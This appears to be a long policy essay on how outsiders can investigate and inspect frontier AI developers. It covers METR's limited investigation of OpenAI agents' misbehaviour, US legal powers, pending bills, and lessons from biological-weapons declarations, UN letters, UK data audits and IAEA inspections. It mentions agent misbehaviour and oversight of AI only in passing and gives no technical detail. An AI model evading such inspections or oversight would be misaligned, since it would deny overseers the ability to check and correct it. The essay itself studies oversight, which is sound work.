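Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The researchers kept one protection, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed cuts, and they declared that it had not. Such a statement is useful for a body without legal power because readers learn whether the inspector thinks the cuts matter, even if they cannot see what is missing.

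METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions on the seven questions. The effect was probably modest, since the report contains plenty that is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers have no way to measure it.

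Commenters on the forum LessWrong were harsher about *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One called the team much too small and the scope much too narrow. Another said that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. This comment undervalues what the researchers learned, but it is right that OpenAI could have ended the arrangement at any point. METR itself had asked for more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, and it acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

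AI developers can choose to let outsiders examine models they use only internally, without waiting for an incident. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Permanent evaluators could have more time than the Hugging Face investigation, which was hampered by a lack of it, and those present before an incident may notice records that a visitor would not know to request. But AP notes that the companies can still limit the evaluators' access and dismiss them. The value of the pledges will depend on whether the evaluators can choose their own questions and publish the answers without the company's consent.

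### Powers written for other purposes

The federal government could demand many of these records under laws that Congress did not write for AI. The broadest is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defence. Ball and Frazier say the power covers testimony and the inspection of books, records and property. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, though the prison term might well deter its executives from refusing.

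The Commerce Department has mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to defence. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, found that it had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order telling the department to use the power to require reports from developers of powerful general-purpose models. Developers had to report on their training runs, on who held the models' weights and how they protected them, and on the results of tests in which experts tried to make the models misbehave. By the end of January 2024 the department said it had begun to require these reports. It released almost no details, so the public could not judge what the companies had sent to officials. Trump revoked the order in 2025.

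Critics of the order said that the act was about increasing production and did not allow the government to restrict it. Bullock and colleagues think this objection is weak because safety testing is part of making a product, and they note that a 2018 survey of suppliers for the C-17 military aircraft included more than ten pages on security spending. They concede that the permanent duty to report was unusual, since earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. Ball and Frazier doubt that the act could force a developer to submit a model for vetting. The two positions are compatible, since the government has a fairly good claim to a developer's test results and security records but a much weaker one to the model itself or to a veto over its release.

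The power also depends on Congress periodically renewing the act. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, though Ball and Frazier still discussed the act as a possible legal basis in May 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to file special reports on their business even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. When it suspects them, it can also demand documents and testimony. It can ask a court to enforce either kind of demand. Bullock and colleagues think the commission might use its powers to keep track of AI development but is unlikely to use them to license it. The commission's ban on deceptive practices could also make the White House accord partly enforceable. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the commission could treat that as deception,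 though it would find it harder to catch a company that did nothing and made no such claim.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses for inquiries connected with legislation. Refusal can lead to prosecution for contempt and up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and an administration friendly to the company may decline to. A committee can publish much of what it obtains, which neither the testing centre nor an invited investigator can do without permission. A subpoena is better suited to investigating what went wrong at one company than to checking every new model.

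None of these powers amounts to routine inspection, because an official must first decide to use them. The June order against Anthropic showed that the government can stop the sale of a model without first gathering much evidence. This is its harshest power, and it seldom uses the milder ones that would help it judge when such an order makes sense.

### Bills for mandatory vetting

Several bills would make the arrangement more stable. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write the testing centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, the bill would mostly let the centre continue its present work with more security, so developers could still refuse to cooperate.

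The draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further. It would give the centre $100 million and the job of licensing private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors, but they could choose which one and would not have to follow its recommendations. An auditor that was too lenient might lose its licence. Transformer reports that a provision overriding state AI laws left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, and that its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

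In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also relies on private auditors. Sexton explains that an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even during development. Under the White House accord, by contrast, an auditor with the same finding has to tell only the company's board.

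Sexton objects that neither proposal requires anyone to decide whether a model is safe before it is released. Developers would also pay their own auditors, who might approve them without proper scrutiny. Sexton wants mandatory vetting of every frontier model by either the government's testing centre or licensed auditors. A government agency could use classified information more easily, but it might take years to vet models that companies replace within months, and the White House could use its veto for political ends. Private auditors might be quicker and better protected from politics, although a member of the president's cabinet would still make the final decision under the FRONTIER Act.

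## How often requests without penalties are answered

There are too few frontier developers to show how often such companies agree to requests they are free to refuse, but other bodies have sent such requests for decades. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised yearly declarations since 1987, the UN's human rights experts write to governments and companies about alleged abuses, and Britain's data protection regulator used to offer free audits that most organisations could decline. Governments and public bodies answered about half or more of these requests, while companies answered less than a third.

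| Request | Period | Sent to | Answered | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons declarations | 2024 | almost 190 states | 113 (about 60%) | any return, even a late one |
| UN letters, all recipients | 2024 | 665 letters | 308 (46%) | a reply on the substance |
| UN letters to governments | March–May 2024 | 142 letters | about half | a reply on the substance |
| UN letters to companies and other bodies | March–May 2024 | 76 letters | 22 (29%) | a reply on the substance |
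| Free data protection audits, companies | 2010–11 | about 79 | about 15 (19%) | agreeing to an audit |
| Free data protection audits, public bodies | 2010–11 | about 21 | about 15 (71%) | agreeing to an audit |

### Declarations about biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspection body. In 1986 its members agreed instead to send each other yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on laboratories and other relevant activities, but a state that sends nothing faces no penalty.

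Participation has grown slowly. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes a small peak in 2016, a dip the next year and a steady rise since, to 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By mid-August 2025, 101 of the 189 member states had sent that year's return. About four in ten members still do not send one, nearly forty years after the first declarations.

The count also includes late and partial returns. The deadline is 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* says that a late return is much better than none, and Nigeria's return for 2025 arrived on 11 August. Under an approach Japan has promoted, a state can start by submitting only the forms for which it has the information. This probably helps governments with few staff, but it also means a state can be counted without declaring everything it was asked about.

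Many of the states that do not reply probably have nothing to hide. To fill in the forms, an official has to collect information from ministries that do not routinely discuss biological weapons with each other, and CBW Events suggests that some governments may not see what the exercise achieves. According to a United Nations briefing in August 2025, there have been repeated discussions since 2012 about how to get more states to take part, and an electronic portal opened in 2018. The rise in returns roughly coincides with the portal's opening, but states were encouraged to take part throughout, so it is hard to tell which helped.

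Outsiders can see which states submitted a return, but can read it only if the state consents. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list restricted access to many returns among the reasons for their limited value, along with low participation, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis. According to CBW Events, diplomats also broadly agree that the returns contain too little detail to judge whether a state complies with the convention. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first year while running a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

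In the 1990s, states began negotiating a legally binding protocol to create a body that could check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention through declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets. The negotiations stopped, and members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention.

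The BWC Working Group was close to the end of its mandate in late 2026, with its last session due to run from 7 to 11 December. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally, by the end of August. Agreement on the whole report was further off than that figure suggests. The group decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that if the whole report fails, no state has to stand by the paragraphs it has already accepted. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and the United States questioned language on "legally binding" verification. Even an agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft proposes another working group to discuss what verification might involve.

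### Letters from the UN's human rights experts

The UN Human Rights Council appoints independent experts, called special procedures, to follow subjects such as torture or the situation in a particular country. An expert who hears of an alleged abuse can describe it in a letter to the government or company concerned and ask for an explanation. The experts cannot make anyone reply, but they publish their letters and any replies after 60 days.

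The UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025) reports that these experts sent 665 letters to 124 states and 145 other recipients in 2024. They received 349 replies, of which 308 were substantive, meaning that they did more than acknowledge receipt. The council has counted only substantive replies since 2019, and it gives a reply rate of 46.62%, slightly above the 46.3% that its own counts produce. Including acknowledgements, as it did before 2019, would raise the 2024 rate to about 52%, so earlier rates are not directly comparable with later ones.

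About 88% of the replies were therefore substantive, but this is weak evidence of their honesty, because a reply counts as substantive even if the government denies every allegation at length.

The reply rate is also a poor measure of a government's human rights record. In the council's lists for March to May 2024 and for December 2024 to February 2025, Iran answered seven of nine letters and North Korea two of three, while France answered none of three. France may have replied after the lists closed, and three letters is a very small sample. Still, a government can employ people to write replies despite a poor record, and one with a better record can be slow to answer.

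Reply rates can also change suddenly. The UN Human Rights Council records that the United States answered seven of nine letters in the first of those periods and that China answered none of five. In the second, the Council's *Communications sent by the special procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2025) records that the United States answered none of ten and China all four. The American change followed President Trump's return to office in January 2025. It lasted, according to the International Service for Human Rights, a campaign group in Geneva, whose *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts* reports that the United States and Israel received the most letters in 2025 and gave no substantive reply to any.

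Companies and other non-governmental bodies answered less often than governments, replying to 22 of 76 letters in the first period and 7 of 26 in the second. Organisations in the United States did worst, with only one substantive reply, from Google, to the 38 letters sent to American addresses in the first list. Letters with neighbouring reference numbers went to Meta, X and Telegram, none of which answered in time.

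However, the American recipients did not all decide independently. Most were arms manufacturers, banks or investment firms, and the council says its experts sent similar letters to many recipients about arms transfers that year. Companies facing the same legal risk may well have received the same advice from their lawyers. The 37 unanswered letters are therefore much weaker evidence about American companies in general than 37 independent decisions would be. But an AI inspector should expect the same pattern, because frontier developers also face similar lawsuits and employ similar lawyers.

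Country visits, which require the state's consent, are even harder for the experts to secure. They made 57 visits to 44 states in 2024. By the end of that year, 128 states had issued standing invitations, but 16 had never accepted a visit despite at least one request. ISHR counted 13 states that had declined or left pending ten or more requests over five years. Nine of the 13 were members of the Human Rights Council, and states seeking election to the council often pledge to cooperate with its experts.

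A legal duty to reply does not ensure a reply if officials can ignore it without penalty. *Global Comparative Testing of Responses to Requests for Information* (Mendel and Vagliano, 2025) reports on 146 requests that volunteers sent to public authorities in 76 states under laws that give people a right to official information. The volunteers got no substantive reply to 38% of the requests and full disclosure in 42%. Because these were different questions to different officials, the result does not measure how much a legal duty raises the reply rate compared with a polite letter.

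### Free audits that most companies declined

Around 2010, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, began promoting voluntary audits of how organisations handled personal data. According to *UK ICO Encourages Voluntary Data Protection Audits and Advisory Visits*, by the law firm Hunton, the audits were free and the ICO promised not to fine organisations for breaches it discovered during them. After each audit, the ICO gave the organisation a detailed report and published a summary.

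Only 19% of the companies that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) contacted agreed to an audit, compared with 71% of public bodies, according to *Businesses must open their doors to audits, says ICO* (2011), a copy of the regulator's press release. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Data Protection E-news* (2011) adds that the ICO had contacted 100 organisations and that 30% agreed. If all three percentages describe the same 100 organisations, they fit 15 acceptances from 79 companies and 15 from 21 public bodies. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are based on very few decisions.

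It is also unclear whom the ICO asked. Information Age reports that the 19% refers to businesses that had voluntarily told the ICO about a data breach that year. If so, the figure may be a poor guide to businesses that had not reported one. The 71% for public bodies is also limited as evidence about voluntary requests, because the ICO could by then compel central government departments to undergo an audit, so any department among the 21 had less to gain by refusing.

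The UK Information Commissioner, Christopher Graham, appealed to companies' concern for their reputation. He called a voluntary audit "a badge of honour" and said he did not want to name and shame anyone, according to Hunton's *UK ICO's Annual Report Shows Private Sector Companies Reported Most Security Breaches*. His office, the ICO, completed 26 audits in 2010–11, 60% more than the year before but still very few for a whole economy. In October 2011 Graham asked for the power to audit companies, local government and the health service without their consent. The ICO's *Compulsory audit powers needed for local government* (2011) says that organisations were blocking audits in sectors where the regulator was worried about the handling of personal data.

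A year later the ICO published the results of more than 60 audits, in which companies did better than local government and the health service (SCL, *ICO Audits*, 2012). The difference between the sectors may be real, but if roughly one company in five accepted an audit, and the well-run ones were the most willing, the ICO would have found good practice among companies even if most of them were careless. Public bodies accepted far more often, so their results should represent their sector more accurately. A regulator that audits only volunteers cannot compare sectors fairly, and it spends its time on the companies that need auditing least.

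### Cambridge Analytica and the power to compel

The ICO gained the power to order audits of health service bodies in 2015, but in early 2018 it still could not order a private company to undergo one. On 7 March 2018 it demanded access to the records of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy suspected of using data taken from millions of Facebook profiles. The company did not respond by the deadline. Elizabeth Denham, then the commissioner, announced on 19 March that she would seek a search warrant. A High Court judge granted it on the evening of 23 March, and ICO officers searched the company's London offices that night.

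Cambridge Analytica had 16 days between the demand and the search, and for the last four it knew that officers were coming. That was enough time to destroy a great deal of evidence. Auditors working for Facebook entered the same offices before the ICO did, because Cambridge Analytica had agreed to let them in and the ICO had to wait for a court. The auditors left only when the ICO asked them to.

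The search still produced far more than a letter could have. The ICO later estimated that it had obtained about 700 terabytes of data from dozens of computers and servers, along with more than 300,000 documents, and it needed until 2020 to finish the investigation. By contrast, its formal notice ordering SCL Elections, a related company, to give the American academic David Carroll the data it held about him produced almost nothing. The company did not comply, and in January 2019 a court fined it £15,000.

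Parliament was already considering a new data protection bill when the scandal broke, and the government strengthened it. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can send any organisation that controls personal data an assessment notice, which is in effect an order to accept an audit. The organisation must let officers into its premises, show them documents and equipment, and make staff available for interview. In some urgent cases officers can come without warning, but they still need a judge's warrant to enter by force. An organisation that ignores a notice can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is also a crime to destroy or falsify information that the ICO has demanded.

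The ICO used the new notices quickly. In July 2018 it announced audits of 11 political parties, and it also sent notices to the three main credit reference agencies, Experian, Equifax and Callcredit (now TransUnion). In 2020 it reported that the agencies had been trading personal data for marketing without most people's knowledge. It seems unlikely that a company would have volunteered for that audit. Equifax and TransUnion made changes that satisfied the ICO, but Experian appealed against the order it received and won on most points. The ICO had used compulsory access to get its evidence, but it still had to persuade a tribunal that the evidence proved a breach.

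The ICO still does many of its audits by agreement. Acceptance rates from before and after 2018 would be hard to compare, though, because a company that agrees today knows that the ICO could otherwise order an audit. In 2025 Parliament also gave the ICO the power to summon people for interview, because documents alone had not always been enough.

### What the rates predict for AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic should be more likely to answer than the average company, so these percentages are not forecasts for them. Both have large legal and policy teams, so they could not easily blame a lack of time for failing to reply, and both depend on the goodwill of governments and customers. Most states that owe a biological declaration are poorer and less closely watched than a frontier developer, and many of the companies that the ICO approached in 2011 were probably unknown to the public.

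However, an AI inspector also asks for more sensitive information. A UN expert asks for an explanation, and a biological declaration is a set of forms, but an incident log could help a rival, a plaintiff or a hacker. Concern for reputation gives a company a reason to be seen cooperating, but a stronger reason to withhold a log that would embarrass it. Consistent with this, companies gave the British institute many models to test but in 2023 refused to hand over model weights.

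Six companies signed the White House accord, and an inspector who wants to know whether all of them keep a rule needs an answer from each. If each company answered independently with a probability of 46%, the rate for UN letters in 2024, all six would answer about once in a hundred attempts. Even at 90% each, all six would answer only 53% of the time. With only six companies, one year of complete answers would not establish a high response rate, because companies that each answered 61% of the time would still all answer in about one year in twenty.

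Developers do not decide independently whether to answer. The White House's request in September 2026 went to two of them at once, and the American arms manufacturers and investors that ignored the UN's letters show that a whole group can stay silent together. An inspector should therefore expect nearly every developer to reply in some years and almost none in others, a variation that an average over several years would hide.

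The records are more useful for judging whether silence suggests a breach. In all of them, many recipients with little to hide seem to have stayed silent. If developers behave similarly, the inspector's situation is closer to the earlier example in which half of the compliant developers refuse, so a refusal is weak evidence of a breach.

### Whether publicity is enough

Publishing requests does not by itself bring close to full compliance, though some people hope that an inspection body without compulsory power could use it to shame developers into replying. The UN's human rights experts already publish their letters and the replies on a website that goes back to 2011, and campaigners draw attention to missing replies. In 2017, for instance, ISHR's *HRC35 │States must respond to allegations of human rights violations* criticised 42 countries for leaving at least one recent letter unanswered.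 In 2024, more than half of the letters still received no substantive reply.

Publishing the letters could still raise the response rate somewhat, since nobody knows what the rate would be if they were secret. The best evidence against a strong effect is that the United States went from answering most letters to answering none while the experts' practice of publishing stayed the same. Google, Meta, X and Telegram also all faced the prospect of publication, and only Google replied. A recipient's politics and legal strategy can easily outweigh any effect of publicity.

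The biological declarations offer slight evidence that publishing which states respond raises participation. The UN lists the states that have sent a declaration, and participation has risen. But states also received training, reminders and easier forms in those years, and a list on a specialist website attracts little attention.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office published summaries about the companies that agreed to audits but did not name those that refused. A company could therefore avoid publicity by refusing, so the audits did not test whether the prospect of being named makes companies cooperate. An AI inspector that published only its findings would create the same incentive to refuse. It would do better to publish every request, the deadline and whether a reply arrived, for all developers on the same day.

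Publicity might work better on AI developers than on governments, because newspapers would report a refusal by OpenAI and customers might ask about it. The British institute regained access to new models within weeks of the press reports in September 2026. But its government was also lobbying, and an inspection body without a powerful government behind it could not count on the same result. Publicity also does little about a developer that replies with a carefully selected log, because the public record will show that it answered the request.

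## Nuclear inspectors in North Korea, Syria and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Unlike the UN's human rights experts, it works under a treaty that obliges most states to admit its inspectors, and nearly all of those states do. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities. But the agency cannot enter a site if the state refuses. Several proposals for an international AI agency copy the IAEA's design, so the refusals by North Korea, Syria and Iran are relevant to them.

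### What the agency may do

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and sends it an initial report of that material. Inspectors visit to check the report, then return for routine inspections of the declared material. On routine visits they may see the state's records and certain agreed points at each site, but they cannot inspect wherever they choose.

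If the state's information is not "adequate", the IAEA can request a special inspection, which may include places the state never declared. The agency's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) quotes the rules. The agency must first consult the state, and it can enter additional places only "in agreement with" it. If the two sides disagree, they can go through a dispute procedure. Without waiting for that procedure, the agency's Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states, can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. The inspectors still cannot enter if the state refuses.

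The Board can then find that the state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, in which case the agency's statute requires the Board to tell all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also find, without proof of cheating, that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons. The agency's only penalties are withdrawing its own technical help and suspending a state's membership rights. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

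In 1997 the Board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, because the older agreements gave inspectors too little access to look for undeclared activities. A state that accepts it must declare much more about its nuclear industry and open more places to inspectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before it visits an undeclared location, but only two hours' notice for certain inspections at declared facilities, and less in exceptional cases. The protocol is voluntary, and even a state that has accepted it can refuse to let inspectors in.

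### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its initial report, it declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the radioactive waste from the same plant.

The inspectors could use these samples to estimate how long the fuel had stayed in the reactor, because that affects the proportions of the isotopes in plutonium. The samples also helped to date the separation, because one isotope slowly decays into another element, americium. By July 1992 the inspectors could not reconcile their measurements with North Korea's account. The waste indicated undeclared plutonium, the declared plutonium should have left waste that the inspectors had not seen, and the analyses suggested several operations rather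 than one. In a briefing to the Security Council, Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993).

The inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, they needed the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium is no larger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the 8 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb would leave 1,600 cubic metres, or nearly two-thirds of an Olympic swimming pool.

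Two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre looked as if they might hold nuclear waste. IAEA officials had visited one of them, a building under military control, in September 1992, and their hosts told them it had one storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, pictures showed workers covering what looked like a waste store with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees. The United States supplied these images, according to a United Nations account of the case.

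Blix first asked for an informal visit because he thought North Korea would accept that more easily than a special inspection. The agency had never before demanded a special inspection at an undeclared site. After two months without success, he formally requested one on 9 February 1993. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. Blix replied that a military site was not exempt if there was evidence that it held nuclear material, and that the agency could not ignore information that fitted its own measurements. He also offered to discuss ways to protect North Korea's legitimate military secrets.

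On 25 February the Board decided that access was essential and urgent. North Korea refused again, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency pointed out that the safeguards agreement still applied, because the treaty requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board made both findings and reported North Korea to the Security Council.

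Baker and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation as an example of a system that presumes a violation when a party will not cooperate, but the Board was more careful in 1993. It found that North Korea had broken its duty to give access and that, without access, the agency could not rule out a diversion of material to weapons. It did not declare that North Korea was building a bomb. Both findings were true regardless of what was under the landscaping, so the Board did not have to guess.

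The referral did not get anyone into the two sites. The Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect (WISE International). In January 1994 a British minister told Parliament that North Korea was still refusing access to the two sites, although it was discussing routine inspections of its declared sites (Hansard, 1994). According to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*, North Korea unloaded fuel rods from its reactor later that year in a way that made it impossible to test how much plutonium it had produced. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

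### Syria, 2007–2026

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. Israel later claimed that Syria had been building a nuclear reactor there with North Korean help, which Syria denied. Syria cleared away the ruins, let agency staff visit the site once, in June 2008, and then refused to let them back. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

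Mediafax's *Siria construia în secret un reactor nuclear sub regimul lui Bashar al-Assad* recounts that the inquiry made little progress for years because President Bashar al-Assad's government did not cooperate and the country was at war. Assad fled in December 2024. *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site* (Fayez and Dincel, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the new government gave inspectors access to a site in Deir ez-Zor province, their first access since 2008. The government also gave them documents.

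Within weeks the agency could replace "very likely" with a firm conclusion. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) cites a confidential report in which the agency said it was "able to establish" that the old government had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel plant or a storage site. Inspectors also found 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal, according to Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026).

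So the Board had been right in 2011, on the basis of one visit and evidence from outside the country, but locating the uranium took 15 years and a new government. The case also shows the value of lasting evidence to inspectors. Uranium metal lasts for decades, whereas an AI developer can delete the records of a training run in an afternoon. New managers or a new owner might be glad to open the files on their predecessors' conduct, but can do so only if the files still exist. A law requiring developers to keep such records for, say, ten years would therefore be useful even while no inspector has the right to read them.

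### Iran, June 2025 to December 2026

Iran had let inspectors in for years before it shut them out. Until June 2025 they visited its facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and they knew its stocks in detail. The most sensitive stock was uranium enriched to 60%, meaning 60% of it was uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons generally use about 90%. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts this stock at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the rest from operating records. If enriched further, it would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

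On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully with an inquiry into undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Meanwhile, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, and the president signed the law on 2 July. Grossi responded that a domestic law did not change Iran's duties under the treaty, as UN News (2025) reported. He was right about the law, but his response did not regain inspectors access to the bombed plants.

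In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. By November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran but none of the damaged ones, according to Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for information on the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

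After that the agency relied heavily on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency could see vehicles in the images but not what they carried. Satellite images of data centres have a similar limit. The agency asked to inspect the complex, and Iran answered that the site had suffered illegal attacks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped until a visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June.

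By then the agency could not provide information on the amount, composition or location of the enriched uranium. A year earlier, it had believed it knew the amount to within a tenth of a kilogram. It also did not know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants was. It had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of counts, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors account for material without remeasuring it all at each visit.

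### Fifteen months to send a report

The Board was slow to use its one power. The statute required it to report its finding of June 2025 to the Security Council, but it put this off at that meeting and again in September, November, March and June. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists these delays. The four governments said that the Board had wanted to give Iran time to change course, but that waiting had not improved Iran's cooperation.

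The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026, intended to end the war, gave some reason for patience. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, but they did so only at Bushehr. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said the United States broke the memorandum three weeks later by resuming its attacks.

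On 9 September the Board finally voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. After the Board last did this, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), a similar response is unlikely this time because Russia and China, which can veto it, have condemned the referral. When the Council met on the matter in October, both voted against adopting the agenda, but they could not block it because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

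Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 13 November Grossi reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and he urged Iran to take gradual steps towards normal inspections. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting six days later. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could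 not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

### Iran's case for refusing

Iran denies that it has suspended its obligations and argues that the war has made them impossible to perform. Najafi relied on two rules of treaty law that allow a state to suspend a duty when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He also pointed out that the agency had itself stopped inspecting and withdrawn its staff because Iran was too dangerous.

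This argument is serious for the bombed plants, at least during the fighting. It is much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not hit, and weaker still for paperwork. Iran could have sent the written report the agency had requested on the damaged facilities and their uranium without admitting any inspectors. In February 2026 the agency also offered to use an office in Tehran to examine the design of the enrichment plant it had not located, but Iran did not arrange this.

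Najafi also argued that a finding of non-compliance needs credible evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material in Iran. But the Board's finding was about cooperation, not diversion. If inspectors had to prove diversion before reporting a state, a state that had diverted material could avoid being reported by keeping them out.

Iran also claims that its enemies have used the inspections against it. American and Israeli attacks followed findings by the agency twice within 18 months, and in November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised efforts to protect confidential information. A state has a strong reason to refuse inspections if it expects the reports to help someone choose targets. An AI developer faces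 the lesser risks of lawsuits and lost secrets, but it will also consider who might read the inspector's findings.

### What an AI inspector could copy

In all three countries the agency could detect a problem without forcing its way in because it could compare what it learned with a legally required declaration. When Syria built a reactor without reporting it, the omission itself was a breach, whatever Syria meant to do with the plutonium. The British and American testing centres' agreements with AI developers do not rest on a complete, legally binding list of models, so a developer that withholds a model from them breaks no law. Some laws now require developers to file or publish certain documents, but these fall far short of an inventory that inspectors can check item by item.

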